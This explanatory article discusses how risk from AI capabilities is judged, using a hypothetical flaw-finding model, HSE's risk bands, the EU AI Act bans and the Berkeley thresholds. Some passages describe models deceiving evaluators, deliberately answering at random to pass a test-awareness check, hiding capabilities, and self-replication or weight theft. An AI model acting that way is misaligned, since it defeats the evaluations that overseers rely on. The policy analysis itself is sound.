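# Acceptable Risk from AI Capabilities: When to Restrict and When to Tolerate with Safeguards

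## What it means to accept a risk from an AI capability

Acceptable risk from AI is the amount of danger that a developer, a government or a society will bear from what a model can do, in return for its benefits. The question arises mainly with general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and are used in chatbots and coding assistants. Some of their abilities could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons, and another worry is that the models might escape human control. For each ability, somebody has to decide whether to forbid it, restrict who may use it, or release it with safeguards. Regulators of reactors, chemical plants and aircraft have made similar decisions for decades, and much of the vocabulary of acceptable risk comes from them.

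### A model that finds flaws in software

Suppose a developer trains a model, the flaw-finder, that reads a program's code, finds mistakes that would let an intruder in, and writes a short working attack to prove that each mistake is real. A company that makes record-keeping software for hospitals runs the flaw-finder on its own code, finds forty mistakes overnight and fixes them. An extortion gang runs it on the same software, gets the same output, and breaks into the hospitals that have not yet installed the fixes.

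The case is invented, but it is close to reality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the review found that such systems can identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, and that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use them in their operations.

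The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes hazard from risk in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). A hazard is a thing's inherent potential to cause harm, and a risk is the chance that the hazard will actually harm someone or something in a specified way. Severity matters too, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a defaced website is a much smaller risk than the same chance of a hospital losing power.

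A capability is something the model can do, such as finding flaws. A use is what a person does with the capability, and why. Safeguards lower the risk while leaving the capability in place. For example, the model refuses some requests, filters block some outputs, staff monitor traffic, and the developer checks who holds an account. In these terms, the ability to find flaws is a hazard, and the size of the risk depends on who can use it, what they want, and what obstacles they face.

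It is not always obvious where to locate the hazard. HSE gives the example of a flammable liquid in a store, where the hazard could be the liquid or the storing of it. HSE looks at the storage, because that is where the remedies are (store none, store less, store something safer, store it better). In the case of the flaw-finder, people who locate the hazard in its skill will first think of not building it or of training the skill away, while those who locate it in public access will first think of vetting and monitoring. Much disagreement about AI capabilities starts with this choice, before either side has estimated anything.

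The same capability can serve both tolerable and intolerable uses, such as repairing one's own code and shutting down a city's power supply. Even a single use can be safe or unsafe depending on who has access. Writing a working attack on a known flaw in a popular payroll program helps the program's maintainers learn which repair is urgent, but if a stranger writes one, thousands of firms may lose their payroll data. The two requests can match word for word, so a developer who reads only the request cannot tell them apart. Knowing who the user is helps, though not completely, since thieves can steal a maintainer's account. Whether a capability such as flaw-finding is tolerable therefore depends on who has it, what they use it for, and which safeguards are in place.

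### The three bands of risk regulation

The standard British scheme for such verdicts came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because the public had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which set out three tests: whether a risk is so great that society must refuse it altogether, whether it is so small that no further precaution is necessary, and, between the two, whether those responsible have reduced it as far as practicable. HSE extended the scheme to workplace hazards generally in 2001 and states on its current website that it still relies on the framework, unchanged.

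| Band | HSE's rule | Where the flaw-finder might belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Nobody may carry on the activity, whatever its benefits, unless they can change it to bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it | Anyone at all can direct the model at hospital and power-grid systems, with no checks |
| Tolerable | People may live with the risk for the sake of the benefits, if those responsible assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it from time to time | Vetted security teams run the model on software in their care, and the developer watches for misuse |
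| Broadly acceptable | The risk is insignificant and under adequate control, and the regulator usually asks for nothing more | The model explains a flaw that everybody repaired years ago |

"Reasonably practicable" has a fairly definite meaning, which is that those who create a risk must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. This test deliberately favours safety. HSE sets numerical boundaries only for risks of death, and otherwise treats the bands as a conceptual model whose boundaries shift with time and circumstance. One society may tolerate a risk that another finds unacceptable, and tolerance may differ between peace and war.

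The bands also combine two kinds of moral reasoning. At the top, HSE sets a fixed limit on the risk to each person, however much everyone else stands to gain. Lower down, it mostly compares costs with benefits. HSE argues against relying on either alone. A rule built on protecting everyone tends in practice to rest on unrealistic worst cases, so it overestimates risk and gives up benefits. A pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, and HSE considers some consequences too extreme to accept however unlikely they are. Both objections recur, almost unchanged, in arguments about AI.

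All three bands involve some risk. HSE said in 1988 that there is no such thing as "nil risk" and that even a remote risk could "just turn up". Each person in Britain then had about a one in ten million chance a year of being killed by lightning. People treated that as negligible and went outdoors, and staying in would have exposed them to the risk of house fires instead. British safety law qualifies many of its duties with "so far as is reasonably practicable" because nobody can guarantee absolute safety. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about AI companies, which necessarily accept some risk when they decide to train or release a model. Their example is a release that raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor will succeed in acquiring a biological weapon. Withholding the flaw-finder also leaves some risk, because the flaws stay in the hospital software and somebody else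 may find them.

For HSE, tolerating a risk means regarding it as real, keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible, while accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is". Writers on AI use the terms more loosely. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "acceptable levels of risk" and "tolerable levels" interchangeably. When an AI company calls a risk acceptable, it usually means a risk in HSE's middle band, which is tolerable only under certain conditions.

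### Why general-purpose models are hard to place

HSE developed its bands for things like chemical plants, which have a site, a known process and a countable number of neighbours. General-purpose models lack most of this. They also have no single intended use, which is where safety standards usually start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing AI standards were developed around narrow systems, such as a program that does one job in one setting. Assessors of a general-purpose model must also consider unintended uses and "foreseeable misuses", but methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and the paper reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. HSE expects firms to deal only with hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. That limit is sensible for a factory,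 but a general-purpose model can attempt almost any task, so much of the dispute is over what counts as foreseeable.

Dual use, meaning that the same ability helps and harms, makes it harder to reduce the danger without losing the benefit. Engineers can often reduce leaks from an industrial plant without changing its product, but a flaw-finding model's list of flaws is both its benefit and its danger. The Frontier Model Forum adds that dual use and the absence of historical data make reliable risk estimates hard to produce. Aviation regulators can set a limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour because they have records of many flight hours and understand how aircraft fail, but nobody has a comparable record for a model released last month.

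A model's capabilities can also change after release. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, summarising the international report, gives unpredictable new capabilities as one reason why risk management remains difficult. They are hard to predict partly because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect it to. The flaw-finder might score modestly when its developer tests it alone, then do far better once a customer gives it a program that runs its attacks and reports which ones worked. An assessment made at release covers only the ways people knew how to use the model at the time.

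Unlike corrosion in a pipe, attackers adapt to safeguards. People who want to use the flaw-finder to attack a hospital will rephrase their requests, split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, and tell each other what worked. heise online reports that safeguards are improving but that people can still get around them, for instance by prompt injection (slipping instructions to a model inside the material it reads). So if a safeguard stopped 99% of last month's attempts, we can't assume it will fail 1% of the time in future, as we might with a valve, because the next attempts will not be a random sample of the old ones.

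Accepting a risk is a more serious decision when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run a copy, and the developer can neither recall it nor monitor its use. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* relays the international report's finding that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins, summarising the same report, adds that users can remove these models' safeguards more easily, and that theft or a leak could put a closed model in the same position.

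In HSE's middle band, a risk is tolerable partly because somebody will review it and reduce it further. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still review the risk but has lost most means of reducing it. Open weights therefore have to be safe enough on the first day, with a margin for whatever people discover later. This standard is demanding for a model that is strong at finding flaws, but a weak one may meet it easily, since a broadly acceptable risk needs little further reduction.

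These features partly favour restriction, but difficulty in placing a model in a band is not reason enough alone to put it in the top one. HSE asks for stricter measures as uncertainty grows, above all when the harm would be irreversible, and people who want to hold the flaw-finder back can fairly cite that rule. Those who want it released can cite HSE's complaint about decisions that rest on worst cases. They can add that the benefits are uncertain too, since nobody knows how many break-ins the repaired hospitals would avoid.

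### From the first company frameworks to Seoul

In 2023, AI companies began to write their own rules of this kind, each in its own terms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Koessler and colleagues describe as mapping specific capabilities to specific safety measures. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted its Preparedness Framework that year.

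The first common promise came on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in Seoul. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would explain how it chose the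 thresholds, give examples, and go ahead with a model only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below them. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

The word "intolerable" echoes HSE's top band, but the Seoul Commitments set only one boundary, whereas HSE sets two, which create three bands. A company whose risk falls below the Seoul boundary has no duty to keep reducing it as far as practicable. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and may define them by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting of use. The Commitments are voluntary, and a company may change its approach if it says so publicly and gives reasons.

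Of the signatories, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had even high-level thresholds, according to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. At the close of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 2024). A month later, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies still did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. By March 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had examined nine company policies published since its previous review and noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung.

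### The order of the decisions

Deciding what to do with the flaw-finder means answering several questions, roughly in this order, though a late answer can reopen an early one.

1. Does any use or outcome stay off the table whatever it would bring? An attack on a power grid is the obvious candidate. A rule of this kind is a red line.
2. For everything else, how likely and how severe a harm is worth bearing for the benefits?
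3. Which measurable ability would carry the risk past that limit? A developer can test whether the model breaks into a mock network. It cannot directly test the probability of a disaster.
4. What would release add to what attackers can already do with existing models and tools? This addition is the marginal risk.
5. What would defenders lose if the developer restricted the model?
6. Who should have access, to which abilities, and after what checks?
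7. With the safeguards in place, is the residual risk small enough, allowing for error in the estimate?

Someone must also have the authority to accept the risk, and someone else must check that decision. In 1988, HSE said that the people who bear a risk, not experts alone, should make the final judgment about whether it is tolerable. Under the Seoul Commitments, the companies that build the models set the thresholds.

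## Uses and capabilities that are ruled out whatever their benefit

Under HSE's scheme, even an activity in the top band can continue if there are exceptional reasons. A red line in the strict sense has no such exception. It rules out an activity in advance, without weighing the benefits of each case. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition instead of management. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 public appeal, urged governments to agree on such limits for AI.

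### A use, a capability or an outcome

A rule against AI attacks on power grids could mean at least three things, each of which would require different work from the flaw-finder's developer.

If the rule bans a use, the developer can make the flaw-finding model as skilled as it likes but must not sell it for the forbidden purpose. It may also have to refuse requests that plainly serve that purpose and cut off customers who pursue it. The company that writes hospital software keeps full use of the model. But since the developer often cannot tell an attacker's request from a maintainer's, it can follow the rule and still help an attacker.

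If the rule bans a capability, the model must be unable to perform it, whoever asks. The developer has to test for the capability during training and, if the model has it, remove it or shelve the model. This rule is simpler to apply because users' intentions no longer matter, but it also blocks beneficial uses. For example, a model that finds security flaws but cannot write a working attack cannot show a hospital-software company which of forty suspected flaws in its code are real.

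A ban on an outcome forbids a result, such as a citywide blackout, however it comes about. Testing the model alone cannot establish that the developer has complied, because the result also depends on the attackers' resources and the grid's defences. The developer has to identify the ways its model could contribute, estimate how likely each one is, and keep monitoring after release. Outcomes are what people want to prevent, but a developer that waits to observe one is too late to prevent it. A workable ban on an outcome therefore needs an earlier trigger for action, often a capability of the model.

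### What the European Union forbids

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, mostly bans uses. Its list of prohibited practices, in Article 5, has applied since 2 February 2025, and Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025) sets out the eight original entries:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of children, disabled people or people in social or economic hardship
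- social scoring that leads to disproportionately bad treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- reading people's emotions in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, which the police may do only in narrow exceptions

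Most of these prohibitions don't restrict the underlying capability. For instance, a company may build face-matching software and sell it to people who want to unlock their phones.

The wording is also narrower than the headings suggest. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, gives the full ban on manipulation, which has four conditions. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An advertisement that persuades someone to buy an expensive coat is well outside the ban.

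According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The assessment concerns only whether a practice fits the article's description of what is banned. If it does, the ban applies, and the company cannot defend the practice as useful.

The European Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year. Its first review, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), gives two conditions for reopening the list. A practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing prohibition, and other EU law must leave a gap. Most of the member states that took part in the consultation saw no need for changes, largely because they had little experience to draw on, as the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August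 2026.

One member state suggested looking at AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other laws seemed to cover the danger well enough, but marked the issue for monitoring. A ban on such systems would probably still have missed the flaw-finder, because its intended purpose is repair.

### The bans on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material

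Two further prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. One covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* recounts that the Commission had not proposed either. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added them in 2026.

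The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets different duties for deployers, who use a system in their work, and providers, who put it on the market. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A provider breaks it if the system exists to make such material, as "nudification" apps do. A provider also breaks it if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. That includes the provider of a general image generator that produces nude images of strangers whenever a user rewords the request, even if the provider never intended this.

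According to the recitals, which explain the law's reasons, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. The law therefore bans a use of the capability and its release without safeguards, but not the capability itself.

The recitals also list acceptable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Because the prohibition is outright, regulators will not weigh the benefits of the images, but they must still judge the residual risk and decide how many images the safeguards can miss before the provider has broken the law.

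AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026) welcomed the proposed ban on sexualised deepfakes because, it said, such content overwhelmingly affects women and has a "silencing effect" on their participation in democracy. It also warned legislators against banning legitimate uses. The final text of the ban does not cover cartoons, edits that expose nothing further, images made with consent, or emergency medical care for patients who cannot give consent. For child abuse material, it leaves national legal defences in place for police investigations and compliance testing.

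EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, is more critical in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). It objects that legislators rushed the bans through and bypassed the annual review, which existed for this purpose, and that companies may still export systems the EU prohibits at home. The objection about exports is more serious for anyone who regards the list as a set of red lines, since a nudification app does the same harm to a woman outside the EU as to one inside it.

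### The Berkeley thresholds

The EU's list is based on rights and includes little about catastrophes. Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, cover both in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy or a society's values, and recommend thresholds in eight categories. Several of the thresholds concern capabilities, and others concern outcomes that nobody could observe before release.

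| Category | Threshold, in substance | What the line describes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | The model is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature or manuals for planning and carrying out an attack | Capability |
| Cyberattacks | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or opens up new targets | Capability and outcome |
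| Model autonomy | It can copy itself or steal its own weights, does research critical to improving AI models, greatly speeds up sensitive research, or can help develop lethal autonomous weapons | Capability |
| Persuasion and manipulation | It helps fraudsters outpace existing techniques, or puts out misinformation that causes immediate severe harm | Capability and outcome |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety | Capability |
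| Toxicity | It complies with requests for illegal toxic content, or its output has strong links to large-scale violence or human rights violations | Behaviour and outcome |
| Discrimination | Its bias exceeds accepted industry standards and leads to substantially unequal results | Outcome |
| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate remedies, leaving large groups with no means to live | Capability and outcome |

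For CBRN weapons, Raman and colleagues define "substantially" in numbers. They use uplift studies, in which some participants plan an attack with the internet alone, others plan one with the internet and the model, and experts rate the plans. A model crosses the threshold if, at any stage of an attack, it raises the attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points, or improves the accuracy or completeness of the plan by as much. It also crosses the threshold if it takes a novice halfway to expert level and the gain is at least 10 points.

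They stop at halfway to leave a safety margin before the model can turn novices into experts. Even so, the figure for success looks lenient. A model that raised an attacker's chances from 10% to 30% would pass that part of the test, and 20 points is a very large increase for an attack that might kill a great many people. The figure makes more sense if it measures the quality of a written plan, since a good plan is still far from a working weapon.

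The threshold for deception has the opposite problem, because its rationale is compelling but it is hard to measure. If a model can fool its evaluators, every other test of it becomes doubtful, and Raman and colleagues are highly confident that developers should not let a model reach this point. Evaluators cannot yet detect deception reliably, so they propose measuring whether the model can tell a test from real use. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, and the proposed limit is 60%. Raman and colleagues call this number preliminary and explain how the measure could fail. A model that had worked out what the test was for could deliberately answer at random and stay under the limit, with a score of about 50%.

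Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify neglecting reasonable efforts to avoid them. Yet they also say that they do not explicitly draw red lines, and that crossing some thresholds should lead to stricter risk management instead of an immediate halt. The thresholds work best as warnings set before a red line is reached. In the paper's example, a model's ability to replicate itself can be the red line, and the threshold belongs several levels before it.

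A model that is very good at finding software flaws might well cross the cyber threshold as worded. If that led to an automatic ban, the ban would prevent the hospitals' repairs as well as the gang's attacks.

### The argument for a flat ban

Put together, the reasons that advocates give for ruling something out in advance form an argument with four premises:

1. The harm is catastrophic or violates a basic right.
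2. A ban would cost little legitimate use.
3. Somebody can check whether a developer has crossed the line.
4. If assessors weigh each case separately, interested parties can game the weighing.

When the harm is grave and the legitimate use small, a flat rule blocks few good uses, because an honest assessor would nearly always reject the activity anyway. But an honest assessor judging case by case could do better than the rule by also allowing the rare good use. The preference for a rule therefore depends heavily on the premise that assessments can be gamed.

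There is some evidence for that premise. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI had once said it would release no model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said that it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". A company might reasonably want such a clause, because holding a model back achieves less once everyone can get the same thing elsewhere. But the clause also lets a company treat a competitor's recklessness as a reason to release its own model. The example also counts against red lines that companies set for themselves, because OpenAI changed its written rule and didn't need anyone else's agreement to do so. If the worry is that developers will game the rules, the red line has to be one that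 they cannot change.

Non-consensual intimate imagery satisfies the premises well. It violates dignity and privacy, and the European Union describes it as sexual violence. Banning it removes hardly any legitimate use, because the definition already excludes consenting adults and the medical exceptions are small. Checking is harder than it looks, because a picture does not show whether the person consented. The law therefore requires a system made for intimate images to collect and demonstrate consent. Testers can also repeatedly try to make a general image generator produce the material. A seller could try to evade the ban by calling a nudification app a photo editor, but the label does not matter because the test is what is foreseeable and reproducible. The premises do not support banning the capability itself, though, because software that depicts bodies realistically is also useful for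 trying on clothes and for medical simulation.

The first premise applies most clearly to the design of a novel pathogen, since a new contagious disease could spread beyond anybody's control. Very few people have a good reason to create one, although some scientists alter dangerous pathogens to study them. The knowledge needed to design one is much more widely useful. Raman and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues made simple changes to a model for finding medicines. In under six hours it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. That experiment involved chemicals rather than pathogens, but a ban on everything that helps in designing pathogens would similarly hinder work on vaccines and treatments.

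Evaluators can't directly test whether a model can help someone create a new pathogen, since that would mean making the pathogen. They have to rely on uplift studies and tests of knowledge instead. Case-by-case weighing would be easy to game, because nobody knows the probabilities. Raman and colleagues mention an estimate by Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, that laboratory accidents could start a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and other researchers contested even that range. An assessor who wanted to approve a model could choose the end of such a range that favoured approval. A flat ban on the use is easy to justify, and so is one on a model that can take somebody from an idea to a new pathogen. Because that capability can't be tested directly, the ban has to take effect at an earlier, measurable threshold, which would restrict some legitimate biology.

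The case for an absolute ban on mass persuasion is weak on nearly every premise. Swaying a whole electorate by deceit would be a grave harm, but teachers, doctors and honest campaigners also try to persuade large numbers of people. Goldman and Kahn cite research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. The line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw, and harder to test for in a laboratory. A ban would also invite gaming, since a government that could forbid "mass persuasion" would be tempted to use the ban against its opponents first. The EU's rule against manipulation avoids many of these problems because it bans a use rather than a capability, and so can require both an objectionable technique and significant harm.

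### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a danger to measure before each release. Its Preparedness Framework had a "Critical" level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a new version that dropped persuasion and tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

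The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion from its framework. OpenAI said that the framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind, which persuasion did not fit, and that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as laws on labelling where content comes from. It said it would keep prohibiting the use of its products to manipulate political views, studying how persuasive its models are, and investigating misuse, so in effect it replaced a limit on the capability with a ban on one use of it.

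A safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, found this reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be much more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies that give a risk lower priority just as their systems approach it. The only technical ground thezvi could find for excluding persuasion was a requirement that harms be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts the point of that requirement, since people can often deal with a slow harm after it starts. But he thinks persuasion may be an exception, because people whom a model had persuaded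 would no longer want to undo it. He adds that no response by society could cope with a model at the old "Critical" level.

thezvi's scenario needs a model far more persuasive than a good campaigner, and he does not show that one was near. OpenAI did not have to show that one was impossible, either. The disagreement is really about tracking, though, and a developer can track a capability without banning it. That persuasion makes a poor red line is a good reason to leave persuasive models legal, but it is no reason to stop measuring them. Difficulty in testing is a better argument, since bad tests can reassure people falsely. Even then, a developer could publish the results with that warning. Bans on use also depend on somebody noticing the misuse, and a developer that knows how persuasive its model is has a better idea of what to look for.

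### Vague lines, hidden abilities and dual use

Critics complain that red lines in general are too vague to obey, and persuasion is an extreme case. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remains unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. The Berkeley paper gives the complaint some support. It quantifies "substantial" for CBRN weapons, but its general definition of the word is only something greater than detectable.

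Raman and colleagues reply that evidence is scarce and the harms severe, so developers and governments should settle for "good, not perfect" thresholds and err on the side of safety. This argument is convincing where the worst cases are obvious, as with an app that exists to undress strangers, but much less so for socioeconomic disruption, because a developer can't tell from the phrase "a substantial number of jobs" when to stop.

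Another objection is that nobody can verify compliance, because users misuse models in private and a model may hide what it can do. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that thresholds should give a measurable point at which to refuse a release, and that independent bodies should help set and check them. Advocates can also cite a survey reported by Raman and colleagues, in which almost 97% of experts thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment once a model breaches a threshold. That shows that a company could stop, but not that it would notice the breach. A safety margin helps when a test is imprecise, but much less when the model performs badly on purpose, so the objection still stands for deception.

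Dual use is the strongest objection to banning capabilities, because it applies even when the line is clear and the tests are good. One reply is to ban the harmful use and the unprotected release but not the capability itself, as the EU did with intimate imagery. Another is to consider how quickly defenders can respond. Raman and colleagues suggest drawing a bright line earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyberattacks, where a more adaptive approach may make sense, because new physical defences are often harder, slower and more expensive than software patches. By that reasoning, a model's ability to find flaws in hospital software should not be banned outright, as long as hospitals can install the patches before attackers find the flaws.

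The EU's approach works best while the provider controls the system. With open weights, the provider loses that control, and Raman and colleagues regard virtually all current safeguards as unreliable. The provider can then do little to enforce a ban on a use and has to rely more on a capability limit. Raman and colleagues therefore advise setting that limit well below expert ability.

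## How the amount of acceptable risk is chosen

Risks that no red line rules out still need a limit. Regulators of reactors, ships and aircraft chose theirs decades ago. Koessler and colleagues reviewed how they did it and found that most appeared to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Some had looked at the risks people already run, and a few had compared costs with benefits. Copying still leaves open how the first industry chose its limit.

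### Inferring a limit from behaviour

The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a way to find such a number in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that a society reaches a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies by trial and error, so analysts can infer that balance from accident and spending records. He compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its economic value. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them, such as electricity generation.

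Regulators have reasoned in the same way. According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK Health and Safety Executive considered the risks people take in everyday activities such as driving, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal, its competitor.

The method works only if people knew the risks they were running and could have avoided them. A miner who takes the only job in town has not shown that he finds its death rate acceptable, and most people who lived with asbestos did not know it could damage their lungs. The method also needs a long record of behaviour, which a new technology lacks. The distinction between chosen and imposed risks carries over best to AI. Patients whose hospital loses its records to a gang using the flaw-finder did not choose that risk. By Starr's reasoning, the limit on risk to them should be far stricter than the limit on risk to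 the developer's own customers.

### Asking people

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies and to say how much risk would be acceptable in each. The respondents generally thought current risks were too high, which is evidence against Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. However, they accepted more risk where they saw more benefit.

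Surveys have weaknesses too. Respondents can demand near-perfect safety from thirty technologies without giving anything up, and a change of wording can change the result. Fischhoff and other colleagues later argued in the book *Acceptable Risk* that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks. They choose an option, with its risks, costs and benefits, because the other options look worse. On this view, how much risk to accept from the flaw-finder depends on what hospitals would do without it. If another tool finds the same flaws more safely, even a small risk may be too much.

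### Comparing costs with benefits

Cost-benefit analysis compares the options in a single unit, usually money. For deaths it relies on the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use about that figure or more, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

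Koessler and colleagues found few regulators that had set their limits through this kind of systematic analysis. The main exception was maritime regulators, who calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for the flaw-finder, because prevented break-ins don't appear in sales figures. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar problem with scientific advances, which could be among AI's largest benefits.

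The method also assumes that one person's gain can make up for another person's loss. Drug regulators mostly avoid this problem because a medicine's benefits and side effects fall on the same patients. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan describe how the Danish and Japanese authorities weigh those benefits against the side effects. Danish regulators keep collecting data after approval, so they can change their decision on a drug.

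### A worked example of "reasonably practicable"

In HSE's middle band, the British test requires precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Suppose that misuse of the flaw-finder causes £2 million of damage in an average year, and that the regulator treats the cost of a precaution as grossly disproportionate when it exceeds five times the damage prevented. The developer considers three precautions in turn. All the figures are invented.

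| Precaution | Yearly cost | Further damage prevented each year | Cost divided by damage prevented | Must the developer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every customer's identity | £200,000 | £1.2 million | 0.17 | Yes |
| Have staff read suspicious sessions | £900,000 | £300,000 | 3 | Yes |
| Run the model only on isolated machines at customers' sites | £12 million | £400,000 | 30 | No |

The staff cost three times what they save, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify hiring them, but the British test still requires the developer to do so. The developer may tolerate the remaining £500,000 of expected damage a year as long as it keeps the risk under review.

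The answer depends on the damage estimates. If more gangs use the model than the developer expected and the real damage is ten times higher, the isolated machines would prevent £4 million of damage a year at a cost of £12 million, and the developer would have to install them. Koessler and colleagues also mention complaints that the test is vague, makes firms harmfully cautious and stifles innovation. Some vagueness comes with judging each case separately. According to Behrens and Özcan, Britain's nuclear regulator does this, and plant operators must justify in writing why they have not reduced the risk further.

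### The numbers other industries use

| Industry | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear | Death of a member of the public, per plant-year | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| US nuclear | Damage to the reactor core, per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 |
| US nuclear | Large release of radioactivity, per reactor-year | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| French nuclear | Reactor failure, per reactor-year | 1 in 100,000 |
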